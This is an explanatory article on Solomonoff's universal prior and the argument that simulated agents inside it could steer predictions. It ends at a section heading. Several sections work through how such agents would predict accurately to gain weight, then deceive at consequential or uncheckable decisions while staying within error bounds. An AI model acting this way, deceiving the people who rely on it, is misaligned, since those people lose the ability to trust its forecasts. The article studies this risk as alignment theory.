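# The malign universal prior and the worry that predictors simulate agents

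## The universal prior, an idealized method of prediction

The universal prior is a probability distribution over sequences of data. It considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight, so a sequence has a high probability when short programs produce it. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a general way to predict from past observations, and prediction using it is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can carry out this method, so it is studied as an ideal. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a blog post that the prior might be malign, meaning that agents with their own aims could shape its outputs. In 2022 several writers applied his argument to language models.

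### Programs as hypotheses

Sequence prediction is the task of giving probabilities to the next item in a sequence, given the items so far. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue on a reference site with many entries on AI alignment, starts with the puzzle 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29. A reader who notices that each number is the sum of the two before it will continue with 47. The dialogue then moves to a robot with a webcam. Each frame amounts to one very long number, and sixty frames arrive every second, so predicting what the robot will see at sunrise means predicting how that sequence continues. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that concept learning, classification and regression can also be rephrased as sequence prediction.

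Solomonoff used computer programs as the candidate explanations. The data and the programs are both strings of 0s and 1s. The programs run on a fixed universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. Each program is the hypothesis that the data are what it prints. Simulating a universe would not be enough to print the webcam's data. As *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains, the program would also need a description of where in space and time the observer sits, because the data are one observer's view and not the universe's whole history.

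A program of L bits gets the weight 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits cut it by a factor of about a thousand. Rathmanner and Hutter interpret this weight as the chance of producing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. They also show that the preference for short programs follows from treating programs alike, by giving the same weight to every string of some great length. A short program followed by arbitrary filler runs just as the short program does. Shorter programs leave more room for filler, so more of the long strings begin with them.

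The universal prior adds up these weights. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here U is the universal machine, |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the star means that anything may follow x. To keep the total from exceeding one, the sum leaves out the copies with filler and counts each program once. Prediction then needs only a division. The probability that symbol a comes next, after the data x, is

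$$M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose, as a toy case, that the machine had only three programs that print anything.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 = 16/128 | 0000000… |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 = 4/128 | 0101010… |
| C | 7 bits | 1/128 | 0101111… |

Program A starts with 16/21 of the total weight. The first symbol is 0, which matches the output of all three programs. The second is 1, which contradicts A, so A permanently drops out of the sum. After the string 0101, B and C remain, with weights 4/128 and 1/128. B outputs 0 next and C outputs 1, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 4/5 and 1 with probability 1/5. If it is 0, C drops out too.

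The ratio between B and C stayed at four to one as long as both fitted the data, because data that both programs print is not evidence for one over the other. When two hypotheses agree on all the data so far and differ only in their predictions about the future, their relative weights depend only on their lengths.

### What the mixture can lose

The usual measure of a probabilistic prediction is the log score, or log loss, which is minus the base-two logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. Lower scores are better. The score is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, and 3 bits if it was 1/8. Because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply to the probability of the whole string, the scores for single symbols add up to minus the logarithm of the string's probability.

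A next-token predictor is a language model trained only to assign probabilities to the next piece of text, and it learns by lowering this score. If the sources of its training data followed the universal prior, the best possible predictor would be Solomonoff induction. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) starts from this idealized limit.

The main theorem compares the mixture of all programs with any single hypothesis inside it. Let h be a hypothesis of K bits. It may leave some things to chance, in which case its K bits fix a rule and further random bits settle whatever the rule leaves open. Write h(x) for the probability that h gives to the string x. The sum M(x) includes the contribution of h, so

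$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K}\, h(x), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad -\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 h(x) + K$$

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this proof in nearly the same form for weighted mixtures in general. On any string, regardless of length, the mixture's total log score is at most K bits worse than h's.

In the toy case, with B as the true source, the mixture loses about 2.07 bits on the second symbol, when the heavily weighted program A fails, and 0.32 bits on the fifth, when C fails. It loses nothing after that, so the total is 2.39 bits, below the theorem's bound of 5.

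The allowance for a 1,000-bit hypothesis is 1,000 bits whether the sequence has a thousand symbols or a trillion. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) concludes that the excess loss per symbol therefore tends to zero as observations accumulate. Rathmanner and Hutter report a related result that Solomonoff proved in 1978. If the data come from any computable source, however random, the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones have a finite expected sum over all time. So the predictions converge on the true probabilities even if nobody has specified in advance what kind of computable source to expect.

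The mixture is not always the best predictor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a sequence of only zeroes. A program that prints only zeroes predicts it perfectly, while the mixture scores slightly worse because it also gives some weight to other possibilities. The K bits are the extra loss that comes from not knowing the right program in advance.

Rathmanner and Hutter note that a bound on a total doesn't guarantee anything about a particular prediction. If the rival gave the true symbol probability 1 each time, a total of 1,000 bits could come from a thousand predictions in which the mixture gave that symbol a 1 in 2 chance, or from a hundred in which it gave a chance of only 1 in 1,024. The theorem doesn't require those hundred to come early.

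An endless run of ones shows how the universal prior's predictions can wobble late in a sequence. After n ones, the probability of a zero is roughly 2^-K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that produces the number n (its Kolmogorov complexity). Because a million has a shorter description than 982,093, "print a million ones, then a zero" is a shorter program than the equivalent for 982,093, and the prior puts more probability on a break after a million ones. Both probabilities are close to negligible, and the theorem ensures that such deviations stay small or rare enough for their sum to be finite.

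In other cases the bound is far too pessimistic. Suppose the data is a single complicated picture, repeated forever, that takes about a million bits to describe. The bound allows a total error of about a million bits, but almost all of that is used up after the picture has appeared once. Rathmanner and Hutter cite a second theorem for this situation, which bounds future error in terms of the number of bits needed to describe the true source given the data so far. For a repeating picture, that is only the few bits needed to express "copy it again".

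### Why it became an ideal

The theorem is attractive because it compares Solomonoff induction with every program at once. Arbital uses the example of an exact copy of the reader. Some program in the mixture computes the forecasts this person would make, though its weight is very low because a person takes so many bits to describe. Solomonoff induction can therefore do only a bounded amount worse than that person, or than any other forecaster a program can copy. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the mixture predicts even an uncomputable source well if some computable method does.

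They also see the method as combining two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham advised preferring the simple ones. The universal prior keeps them all but gives the simple ones more weight. In 1997 Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) still calls it that, with the qualifier "arguably", for cases where one knows nothing special about the data.

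The usual comparison is with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power, by following every line of play to the end of the game. No machine can do that, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching a tiny fraction of those lines. The speakers in Arbital's dialogue value such an unreachable solution because it makes clear what problem the practical methods are trying to solve. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's ideal offers much guidance to machine learning.

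### What the ideal leaves out

To find M(x) exactly, one would have to know for every program whether its output ever begins with x. A program may print nothing for a million years and then print x, and no general procedure can distinguish such programs from those that never print anything. Running more programs for longer gives an estimate of M(x) that rises towards the true value, but no one can tell how far below that value it still is. A prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, so its estimate can rise or fall, and more computing does not guarantee a better answer at each step.

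No computable method of prediction can have Solomonoff's guarantee. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963, and Sterkenburg sets it out in a simple form. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for each next symbol and writing down a symbol to which it gave a probability of 1/2 or less. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol of this sequence, so its total loss grows without limit. Yet because the predictor is computable, a program only slightly longer than its own code can print the sequence without error.

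A program's weight depends on its length and not on its running time. A program that answers in a microsecond has the same weight as an equally long program that needs longer than the age of the universe for each symbol. A few pages of code could therefore simulate an enormous world in full detail, with no reduction in weight for the computation required. Leonid Levin's version of complexity, however, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so doubling the time has the same effect as adding one bit to the program. The speed prior is a variant of the universal prior that also penalizes long running times.

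The weights also depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translator program of some fixed length, say c bits. Changing the machine therefore lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most c bits, and worsens the error bound by no more than that. Andrei Kolmogorov, who arrived at the same measure independently, called it "almost invariant" for this reason, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*.

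A 100-bit translator between two programming languages can shift the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Enough data on which the two hypotheses make different predictions will overcome any such factor. But Sterkenburg points out that if one fixes the sequence first and picks the machine afterwards, the difference in complexity can be arbitrarily large, because one can always design a machine on which that sequence has a very short program. When two hypotheses both fit all the data so far, the choice of language may decide which gets more weight.

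### A predictor without goals

Most worries about advanced AI concern systems that plan. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes reasoning that picks an action because it forecasts that the action will lead to a preferred outcome. An agent that acts on such reasoning is called a consequentialist, which here does not mean a follower of the ethical theory. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist within chess. People are consequentialists across domains, as when someone enters a chess tournament to win money to rent a car to fetch the milk. Arbital traces many feared AI behaviours to such reasoning, including resisting shutdown and deceiving programmers, because these are useful steps towards a great many goals.

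One response was to look for useful systems that do not choose actions to bring about particular results. An oracle would only answer questions, and an imitator would only do what some human would have done. Solomonoff induction looks like the clearest example. Its formula has no term for a preferred state of the world, and its probabilities follow from the data and the lengths of the programs, regardless of how anyone uses them.

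Arbital had already expressed doubt that consequentialism could be removed so easily, because an AI that imitates a person making plans must represent the planning somewhere inside itself. The mixture of all programs is an extreme example, because it includes a copy of every human forecaster and any other planner that a program can describe. Christiano's post was about what such planners might do with the weight the mixture gives them.

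## The argument that agents inside the universal prior could steer its predictions

### An earlier version, for an AI with goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described a related attack in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an Arbital page last revised in March 2016. The attack targets an AI whose goals refer to the causes of what it senses. Suppose an AI is built to do what its programmers really mean, but it knows them only through their keystrokes. It then has to infer who or what produces the keystrokes.

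A powerful, distant agent could exploit that inference by simulating many AIs of the same type. If the local AI cannot tell itself apart from the simulated ones, and they greatly outnumber it, the most likely explanation of the keystrokes it receives is that it is in one of the simulations. The distant agent then controls what is most likely true of the AI's surroundings, including its "programmers".

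No signal passes between the distant superintelligence and the local AI. Yudkowsky notes that the damage comes from the local AI's own model of distant superintelligences, and he lists three conditions under which he expects the attack to work by default. The AI has to reason about the causes of its sense data in roughly the way just described. It has to expect that distant superintelligences care about its part of the universe and treat their own choices as linked to what others conclude about those choices. A change in its beliefs about its environment also has to be enough to redirect its goals. By running some simulations, the attacker could gain everything the AI would go on to control. Yudkowsky advised that an AI should probably not think about distant superintelligences at all unless it is fully autonomous.

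Yudkowsky credited Christiano with recognizing the problem as a security issue, and mentioned an earlier, less general version by Rolf Nelson. In his blog post later that year, Christiano applied the idea to the universal prior, which has no goals to redirect. Yudkowsky's advice doesn't help there, because the universal prior gives weight to every program, including those that simulate distant superintelligences, and leaving them out would make it a different prior.

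### Christiano's camera

Christiano imagines that someone in 2020 builds a camera for an AI, records its bits, conditions the universal prior on them, and uses the predictions to make economically significant decisions. They want to rely on a program that simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records, which later writers call the intended generator.

The laws of physics may fit into a short program, but finding the camera takes much more code. The program has to pick out Earth from all the planets, find this one device on Earth, follow it as it moves, and convert the light that reaches it into bits just as its electronics do. Christiano concluded that this description is much shorter than what existing compression methods would produce for the same data, but long enough that a quite different program might be shorter still.

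The rival he had in mind is a program that simulates some other, simpler universe. Intelligent beings evolve there, work out what the camera in our universe records, and write it in the part of their universe from which the program reads its output. That part is the output channel. Christiano calls these beings consequentialists. His case that they could take over the predictions has five steps:

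1. Very short programs compute lawful universes in which life arises.
2. Some of that life wants to influence whoever uses the universal prior.
3. It can guess which output channel a program reads, and control it.
4. It aims only at the sequences that matter, and so has a shorter total description than the intended generator.
5. After predicting well, it distorts a prediction when that pays.

### How the steps work

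Step 1 depends on how little a program has to specify. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. The game takes very little code, and its patterns can work as a computer. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which uses another name for the universal prior, gives the game as an example of a universe with a tiny program. Christiano guesses that Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape, may need only two to four internal states to run a universe that could support life.

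The program contains the laws and perhaps a starting arrangement. It doesn't need to describe the inhabitants, because they evolve as it runs, and running time doesn't reduce a program's weight. Christiano expects that, given long enough, life would spread until it controlled most of such a universe.

Inhabitants who worked out their own physics would notice that a short program computes their universe, so their behaviour affects the universal prior. They would then have some influence over anyone who makes decisions with that prior. Xu gives the example of someone using it to decide which program to write and run next. Agents who could sway that decision might get people in another universe to write a program that contains those agents.

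The argument can hold even if only some civilizations would try to steer the predictions. A hypothesis can leave some things to chance, and a chance outcome takes more bits to specify the less probable it is. If only one civilization in a thousand would try, the hypothesis that contains it becomes about 10 bits longer. Christiano regards 10 bits as significant but not a huge deal. Others think such civilizations would be far rarer.

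The inhabitants don't know where their output channel is, because many programs run the same universe and differ only in the rule for reading bits out of it. Xu invents a rule for our universe: from the year 2100, print 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and 0 if there isn't. People could control what that program prints by moving iron, but the rule is long, so the program has little weight. Xu supposes that agents would search for the shortest rules and write their message in the places those rules read, using many channels at once. Programs that read from elsewhere print something unrelated and soon drop out of the mixture because their output doesn't match the camera's data.

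In a later exchange with a critic, Christiano said he expects these agents' channels to need much shorter rules than the camera does. The camera's builders gave no thought to whether a short rule could read it, while the agents could arrange star-sized clumps of matter into a pattern or repeat their message in a vast number of places. The critic replied that beings inside a universe can learn almost nothing about how a program outside it reads their world.

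Step 4 is about what the agents write. They cannot copy the data of every possible sensor in every universe, but they can simulate other universes, look for people who use the universal prior for something important, and copy the data those people feed into it.

The agents shorten the description by targeting only the data streams on which important decisions rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program could read a stream of data from 2^200 places in our universe. Pointing to one of them takes 200 bits. Suppose also that important decisions rest on only one in a quadrillion of these streams, a ratio Christiano has used as an illustration. A quadrillion is about 2^50, so about 2^150 streams remain, and pointing to one takes only about 150 bits. This saving of about 50 bits is an importance update, though Christiano calls it the anthropic update. The agents can shorten the description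 further by favouring people whose version of the prior, which depends on the choice of universal machine, happens to give the agents' own universe an especially short program.

One might expect a program with agents in it to be longer than the intended generator in any case, because the agents need all the information about the camera and the program needs the agents too. Neither half of this is quite right. The program gets the agents by running simple laws for a long time. The agents get the camera's data by working out our universe for themselves, so the program has to settle only which of the important sequences they choose to copy. The two totals to compare are roughly these:

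$$L_{\text{intended}} = \text{our physics} + \text{the camera's place and wiring}$$

$$L_{\text{agents}} = \text{their physics} + \text{output rule} + \text{decision to take part} + \text{choice among sequences that matter}$$

Christiano believes that the second total is smaller, perhaps by a wide margin. He also argues that, averaged over all the places where people make important decisions with the prior, no method of prediction can score better than the true distribution of the data in those places. Agents who copy that distribution should therefore gain weight, on average, as the data accumulate.

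Christiano expects some civilizations to predict accurately forever, but he thinks most would have an agenda and would eventually give up part of their weight to gain influence. Suppose the camera's owners are choosing between two designs for a factory. For each design, they add a record of choosing it to the data and ask the predictor what the camera would show afterwards. If agents hold most of the weight, they can make the predictor forecast a disaster for the design they dislike.

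### Mikulik's single premise and Xu's programming language

*Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts about Christiano's argument and its variations, written between 2018 and 2025. Vlad Mikulik had found the original argument confusing, and in one of the earliest posts, from July 2018, he reduced it to the premise that, for some strings, it is easier to specify a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string than to specify the string's intended generator. If so, programs containing reasoners supply most of the universal prior's probability for those strings.

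Mikulik's premise is weaker than Christiano's because it doesn't require that the reasoners evolved or even that they live in a universe. Mikulik reads most of Christiano's post as one way to show that some strings are affected, and he doubts that all or even most are. He also separates the effect on the prior from any story about agents escaping into our world. He finds it troubling enough that reasoners with their own aims influence the probabilities.

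His main example has two strings that begin identically. One is the true continuation of some data that a civilization will use to make a decision, and the other differs from it only after the decision. A program that described the altered string directly would be very long, since no natural process produces that string. But a simulated reasoner who had searched through possible civilizations might choose to output exactly that string, making it far more probable than its direct description would.

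Xu explains why the shortest program that produces a given output could be one that simulates another universe. He imagines a programming language called python^10, which is like Python except that every letter or digit outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. The interpreter deletes any that don't, then runs what remains as Python. Writing "print" therefore takes fifty characters.

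Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, and the rule of ten doesn't apply inside the quotation marks. By Xu's rules, a program that prints "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters if written directly and 66 if it goes through exec. The saving grows quickly with longer programs, because each further letter of code takes ten characters directly and one through exec. So nearly every longer program is shortest when written as exec and a piece of ordinary Python. If python^10 had some security feature that Python lacks, almost none of the shortest programs would have it.

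Xu then lists ways a program could predict what a person will type next. It could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or our universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have reason to simulate ours, and print what they report. If that other universe is simpler than ours, it may play the role of exec. The predictions would then depend on beings who may want something from us.

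The python^10 comparison shows how an indirect program can be the shortest. The saving there is obvious because the rule of ten makes direct programs so long. To show that the same holds for the camera, someone would have to count the bits in both the direct and indirect programs. Xu's argument needs only one simple universe whose inhabitants take an interest in us, and that universe needs to be simple only in comparison with other programs that predict equally well.

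### Whether a turn makes a program longer

Xu considers an objection to step 5 that he calls "malign implies complex". A program that predicts the first N bits correctly and then turns malign seems to need everything that a good predictor needs, plus an instruction to change its behaviour after bit N. It must therefore be longer and have less weight than the good predictor, so the prediction follows the good predictor.

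The objection is correct for programs made by adding a later switch to wrong predictions to a good predictor, because the intended generator with the extra line "after bit N, print the opposite" is longer than the generator alone.

Xu replies that the agents' program contains no separate instruction to start deceiving. It consists of the laws of a universe and a rule for reading output. The agents in that universe choose to predict well, because that gives them weight, and to deceive when it is useful. The same code produces both the accurate predictions and the deception, so there is no instruction to remove that would make the program shorter.

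A different simple universe, or a different outcome of chance in the same one, might produce an honest civilization that predicts accurately forever. Some hypotheses of this kind may be as short as the deceptive ones, or shorter. But both kinds make the same predictions until the first deception, so a long record of good predictions doesn't favour the honest agents. If Christiano is right that most civilizations would have an agenda, most of the weight on agents belongs to ones that will eventually deceive the predictor.

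The objection still has force when the intended generator is the shortest program that fits the data. The agents then have little weight, so their plans make little difference, however few bits those plans add. Xu's answer explains why the turn needs no extra bits, but it doesn't show that the agents outweigh the intended generator, which is left to step 4.

### What the error bound permits

Solomonoff's theorem limits the mixture's log loss to at most K bits more than that of any K-bit hypothesis, including the intended generator. This bound does not rule out lasting harm from agents with goals.

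Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why he came to take the argument more seriously. In the comments, one person defended a computable version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Another asked how anyone could be sure that the programs it came to rely on would have no goals of their own. The defender replied, "Because we have the prediction error bounds."

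The sceptic didn't dispute the theorem, but argued that hypotheses with goals also predict very well on average over all predictions, so they stay well below the bound and can choose when to make their deliberate errors. The sceptic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bounds exclude such hypotheses. The defender repeated that the bound covers the total expected error over all the data, and neither persuaded the other.

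A numerical example supports the sceptic. If the mixture contained only the intended generator and an agent hypothesis 100 bits shorter, the agent hypothesis would start with 2^100 times as much weight, and it would keep that lead for as long as the two made the same predictions.

Then the agents start to deceive. They give the true value of some symbol that matters to them a probability of 1%, while the intended generator gives it practically 100%. The ratio falls by a factor of 100, so the agents' lead shrinks by about 6.6 bits. Fifteen such errors reduce the lead by 99.7 bits, which leaves the agents very slightly ahead, and the sixteenth puts them behind.

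| Errors the agents have made so far | Weight of the agent hypothesis relative to the intended generator | Probability the mixture gives the truth when they next deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^100 (about 10^30) | 1% |
| 14 | 127 | 1.8% |
| 15 | 1.27 | 45% |
| 16 | 0.013 | 99% |

Over the whole episode, the mixture loses 100 bits more than the intended generator. If that generator is 1,000 bits long, the theorem allows up to 1,000 bits of extra loss. The agents' lead can never exceed the length of the intended generator, because their own program cannot have a negative length, so the theorem holds even if they use the whole lead for deception.

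The agents can also use their lead in other ways. If they give the true next symbol a one-in-a-million chance, they lose about 20 bits, so they can do this five times. If they give an even chance to a symbol that was certain, they lose one bit, so they can do this a hundred times. Or they can use the entire lead on one symbol.

A person watching the forecasts might well lose confidence after the first confident mistake, long before the formula moves much weight away from the agent hypothesis. This protects people when mistakes are visible and the results can be undone, but much less when the first wrong forecast leads to an irreversible decision. If the agent hypothesis were 100 bits longer than the intended generator instead of 100 bits shorter, it would start with about one part in 10^30 of the weight, and its errors would barely affect the mixture's predictions.

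### Whether the lead runs out over time

In the example, the agents start with a certain amount of weight and lose some with each deception. Wyeth discusses a version in which they might regain it. The inhabitants of one universe, Predictoria, rely on the universal prior. The inhabitants of another, Adversaria, run many simulations of Predictoria and interfere with them right after important decisions. Every important decision that is not followed by interference should count against the hypothesis that Predictoria is one of these simulations.

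Wei Dai, whose response Wyeth quotes, thinks the simulators could avoid this loss. Some time after interfering with a simulation, they could stop it and use the computing power to start a new one from a copy of Predictoria that has seen no interference. The undisturbed simulations would then keep their combined weight relative to the real Predictoria, however many years passed without interference.

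Wyeth answers with a counting argument. A complete hypothesis also has to specify the moment of interference, and a moment that needs a long description makes the hypothesis longer. Only so many moments can have short descriptions, since there are only about a million strings of under 20 bits. Such moments become rarer over time, so Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth calls this fairly clear-cut but doesn't think it settles the matter. Description lengths grow very slowly, so the fear of interference could affect Predictoria for many years, especially around important moments.

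### Predictions that nobody can check

A reviewer of Xu's post used Solomonoff's guarantees to make the most optimistic case. In the limit of large data, no computable method predicts better than the mixture in any computable world, so agents cannot keep distorting predictions without eventually losing all their influence. The reviewer concluded that the problem must go away if the predictor gets enough data before anyone uses it, though nobody can calculate how much is enough.

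The conclusion is too strong for any finite amount of data. Training removes agents who have already made errors, but it does not penalize those who predict accurately throughout and wait for a question that matters.

The reviewer also noted that the guarantee applies only to computable worlds. It therefore doesn't cover the world of people who make decisions with the universal prior, because that world contains the uncomputable predictor and events in it depend on the predictor's output.

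Suppose the agents forecast a disaster for one of the two factory designs, and the owners build the other. The camera never shows what the rejected factory would have done, so no data contradict the forecast and the agents lose no weight. The sceptic under Wyeth's post made the same point about false predictions for options that people are unlikely to choose. The limit of fifteen errors applies only to errors that the data expose. A forecast can also help cause what it predicts, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money.

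A commenter on Xu's post wrote that malign behaviour is possible if people cannot get feedback on some important decisions and agents in the prior can recognize those decisions. The agents can then predict accurately everywhere else. The commenter granted that the malignity of the universal prior does not matter much if people get feedback on every important decision and have time to recover from a catastrophe.

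The reviewer liked this account but thought feedback mattered mainly as information. People need to be able to tell which answer is right in every class of question the agents could recognize, so they can include examples of each class in the training data. The commenter replied that people also have to find the relevant questions, either by searching for them in advance or by correcting the predictor when they come up. If the search misses one and the error is catastrophic, knowing the right answer afterwards doesn't help.

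## Whether such agents have the shorter description

The agents' influence depends on how the length of their program compares with that of the intended generator. Christiano told a critic that "the entire game is in the constants", meaning the fixed number of bits that each hypothesis needs. Nobody has written either program, so every figure in the debate is an estimate, and most are guesses.

A difference of a few dozen bits in description length is enough to matter. In a comment under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano considered safeguards such as a confidence threshold, which makes a system hold back when hypotheses with enough weight disagree. He thought these safeguards stop working once agents hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight. On that view, they work only if the honest hypothesis is at most about 30 bits longer than the agents', since 2^30 is about a billion.

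### Adding up the agents' side

Xu estimated how many bits it takes to describe a universe that contains agents, using Conway's Game of Life. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have produced versions of the game in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language, and Xu took the shortest. He allowed 8 bytes for a starting pattern, which is one bit for each cell of an 8-by-8 square, and 2 bytes for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps". The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He gave 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range, which is 80 to 8,000 bits.

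The agents also have to decide to try to influence the prior. In Christiano's example, a civilization does so with a probability of only 1%, which adds about 7 bits to the description.

| Item | Bits | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 48 | An actual 6-byte program, in a language that suits it |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 64 | Guess |
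| Rule for reading the output | 16 | Guess |
| Decision to take part | 7 | Illustration, assuming a 1% chance |
| Total before the agents choose a target | 135 | |

The starting pattern is the least certain item. Xu's evidence is that ten cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and that a twelve-cell pattern copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. Growth and copying fall far short of intelligence, and Xu says he is no expert. The 6-byte figure also holds only if the universal machine resembles that language. In the 96-byte language the same universe would take 106 bytes, or 848 bits, though some other universe might be shorter there.

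Christiano's own guesses are lower. A Turing machine with one tape and two symbols needs two rules per state, each giving the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If his machine with two to four states is of this kind, writing out its rules plainly takes 12 bits for two states and 32 bits for four. In 2016 he thought it plausible that agents trying to influence the prior hold more than a millionth or a billionth of its weight, excluding programs that do nothing interesting. Those fractions correspond to about 20 and 30 bits for everything in the table.

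### Comparing it with the intended generator

In January 2020, a LessWrong user guessed that the laws of physics take a few hundred bits to describe and that the full description of the intended generator probably takes more than 10,000. The full description also includes the camera's location and wiring, and the particular outcomes of quantum chance that led to the camera.

A comparison of 135 bits with 10,000 would leave the intended generator with almost no weight. But the agents still have to pick out this camera from everything else they might copy. Suppose they choose their targets in proportion to the weight that the universal prior gives each one. Choosing the camera then costs them as many bits as the intended generator has, less whatever they save by ignoring sequences that don't matter to them:

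$$L_{\text{agents}} = 135 + L_{\text{intended}} - S$$

The agents have the shorter description only if the saving S is more than 135 bits.

Xu offered two figures that bear on S. He supposed that one decision in a thousand is important enough for the agents to care about, which saves 10 bits. He also supposed that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the agents' own universe, which saves another 20 to 30 bits. If the agents saved only these 30 to 40 bits, their program would be 95 to 105 bits longer than the intended generator and would have no noticeable effect on predictions.

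The figures leave out most of the possible saving, however. Xu's one in a thousand is a share of the decisions that people already make with the universal prior, but almost all data is not used for any such decision, and the agents can skip that too. Xu hinted at the size of this larger saving when he estimated that the predictor's data would contain a megabyte or more of distinguishing information (about 8 million bits) by the time anyone relied on it. He reasoned that most programs simulate no universe, most universes may have no observers, and few observers would ever make important decisions with the prior. He acknowledged some "cart-horse issues" with the estimate.

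Xu concluded that any program consistent with the data would be at least a million bytes long. A universe with agents would use only 10 to 1,000 of those bytes, and the rest could specify agents who care about this particular decision. This doesn't settle the comparison, because a megabyte of raw data may have a much shorter description, and the intended generator has to account for the same data. Xu's numbers therefore put S between 30 bits and 8 million bits, while the agents need 135.

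A reviewer of Xu's post found the same gap. The reviewer wrote that one would have to know how many universes of agents there are among programs up to some length, and how many people make decisions with the prior, and that both are hard to count in a verbal argument. None of the objections Xu had anticipated dealt with these numbers, and the reviewer asked Xu to at least try to estimate them.

Christiano preferred to count the targets directly. If the agents divide their effort evenly among 2^N predictions, choosing one takes N bits, regardless of how long the direct description of the camera is. If they had as many targets as there are atoms in the observable universe, N would be about 266 and their total description length about 401 bits, far shorter than a 10,000-bit intended generator. But quantum chance makes N hard to estimate. If Earth's history could have gone in 2^5,000 ways that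 each led to an important camera, the agents would have to choose among those histories as well.

### What the agents know about importance and language

An ordinary program might make the same saving by containing a definition of "important". The critic to whom Christiano made his remark about constants thought this would be easy. The critic argued that if predicting a sequence is useful, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should give a way to compute the sequence without any agents. Christiano answered that a camera on which a robot bases its decisions is no simpler to specify than any other place on Earth, only more important. To single it out, a program would have to define what it means for people's predictions to matter and specify which version of the universal prior those people use.

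The January 2020 post was about this last item. Its author split what Christiano calls the anthropic update into two parts. The author accepted the first, the importance update, and called the second the lexical update because it depends on the programming language.

Suppose the camera's owners define their prior with a universal machine V. In the lexical update, the agents find that their own physics has a very short program on V. They can then infer that anyone who gives them much weight probably uses V or something like it, so they aim only at users of V. A program without agents cannot observe this, so it must contain a description of V to search for important decisions made with V. Christiano thinks describing a language within itself takes far more bits than describing the simplest universes in that language.

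The post's author suspected that this advantage cancels out. Suppose a machine U sets the standard for which programs are worth controlling. Agents whose universe is short on another machine V would want to control programs that are short on V, and would care less about programs that are short on U. The harder it is to describe U on V, the less they would care about those programs, and the more bits it would take to find a civilization that tried to control them. On average, this loss should be as large as the gain.

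Christiano replied that he still tentatively thought the update worked, though he might be missing something. The post's author then redid the sum. Imagine a short program Q that takes two machines, X and Y, and lists every place where people use Y for their prior, weighted by its effect on programs that are short on X. Let K be the length of the shortest description on V. A direct search for the camera has to supply Q with both machines:

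$$\text{direct search} = K(U) + K(V) + K(\text{camera} \mid Q)$$

$$\text{agents} = K(U) + K(\text{camera} \mid Q)$$

Getting agents who care about U still takes K(U) bits, but they already know V, which saves K(V) bits. The author later added a correction at the top of the post, accepting that the lexical update is real. This sum covers only the search for a target, so the bits needed to produce the agents must be added.

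### Channels that are too early or too fast

The short reading rule in Xu's count assumes that the agents can control what it reads, but Xu considered two reasons why they might not. The simplest rule for a Game of Life universe reads one cell, starting at the first step. Life would arise there only much later, and by then the program would have printed a long stretch of output that nobody controlled. Similarly, most of our own universe is too far away for humanity ever to affect.

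Xu replies, crediting Christiano, that the intended generator cannot start at the first step either, because it has to wait until someone builds the camera. A late start also adds little to the description length if the number of the starting step has a short description. Xu mentions the busy beaver numbers, which count how long the longest-running programs of each size run before halting. They grow so fast that a very short program can specify an enormous time.

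Another reader had made the same objection and then thought of a way around it. A program could watch one place for a short sequence that is unlikely to occur naturally, and start reading when it appears. The inhabitants could then study the prior for as long as they liked before writing that sequence.

The other problem is that a simple rule might read a cell at every step of the game, and no machine inside the game could simulate Earth fast enough to keep up. Xu answers that the agents could work out their predictions first and broadcast them later. He grants that it may be impossible to build something that sets a cell to any chosen value at every step, just as the speed of light rules out some signals in our universe. The agents would then use the simplest channel they can control, which would make their program longer by an amount nobody has estimated.

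### Cohen's write-only tape

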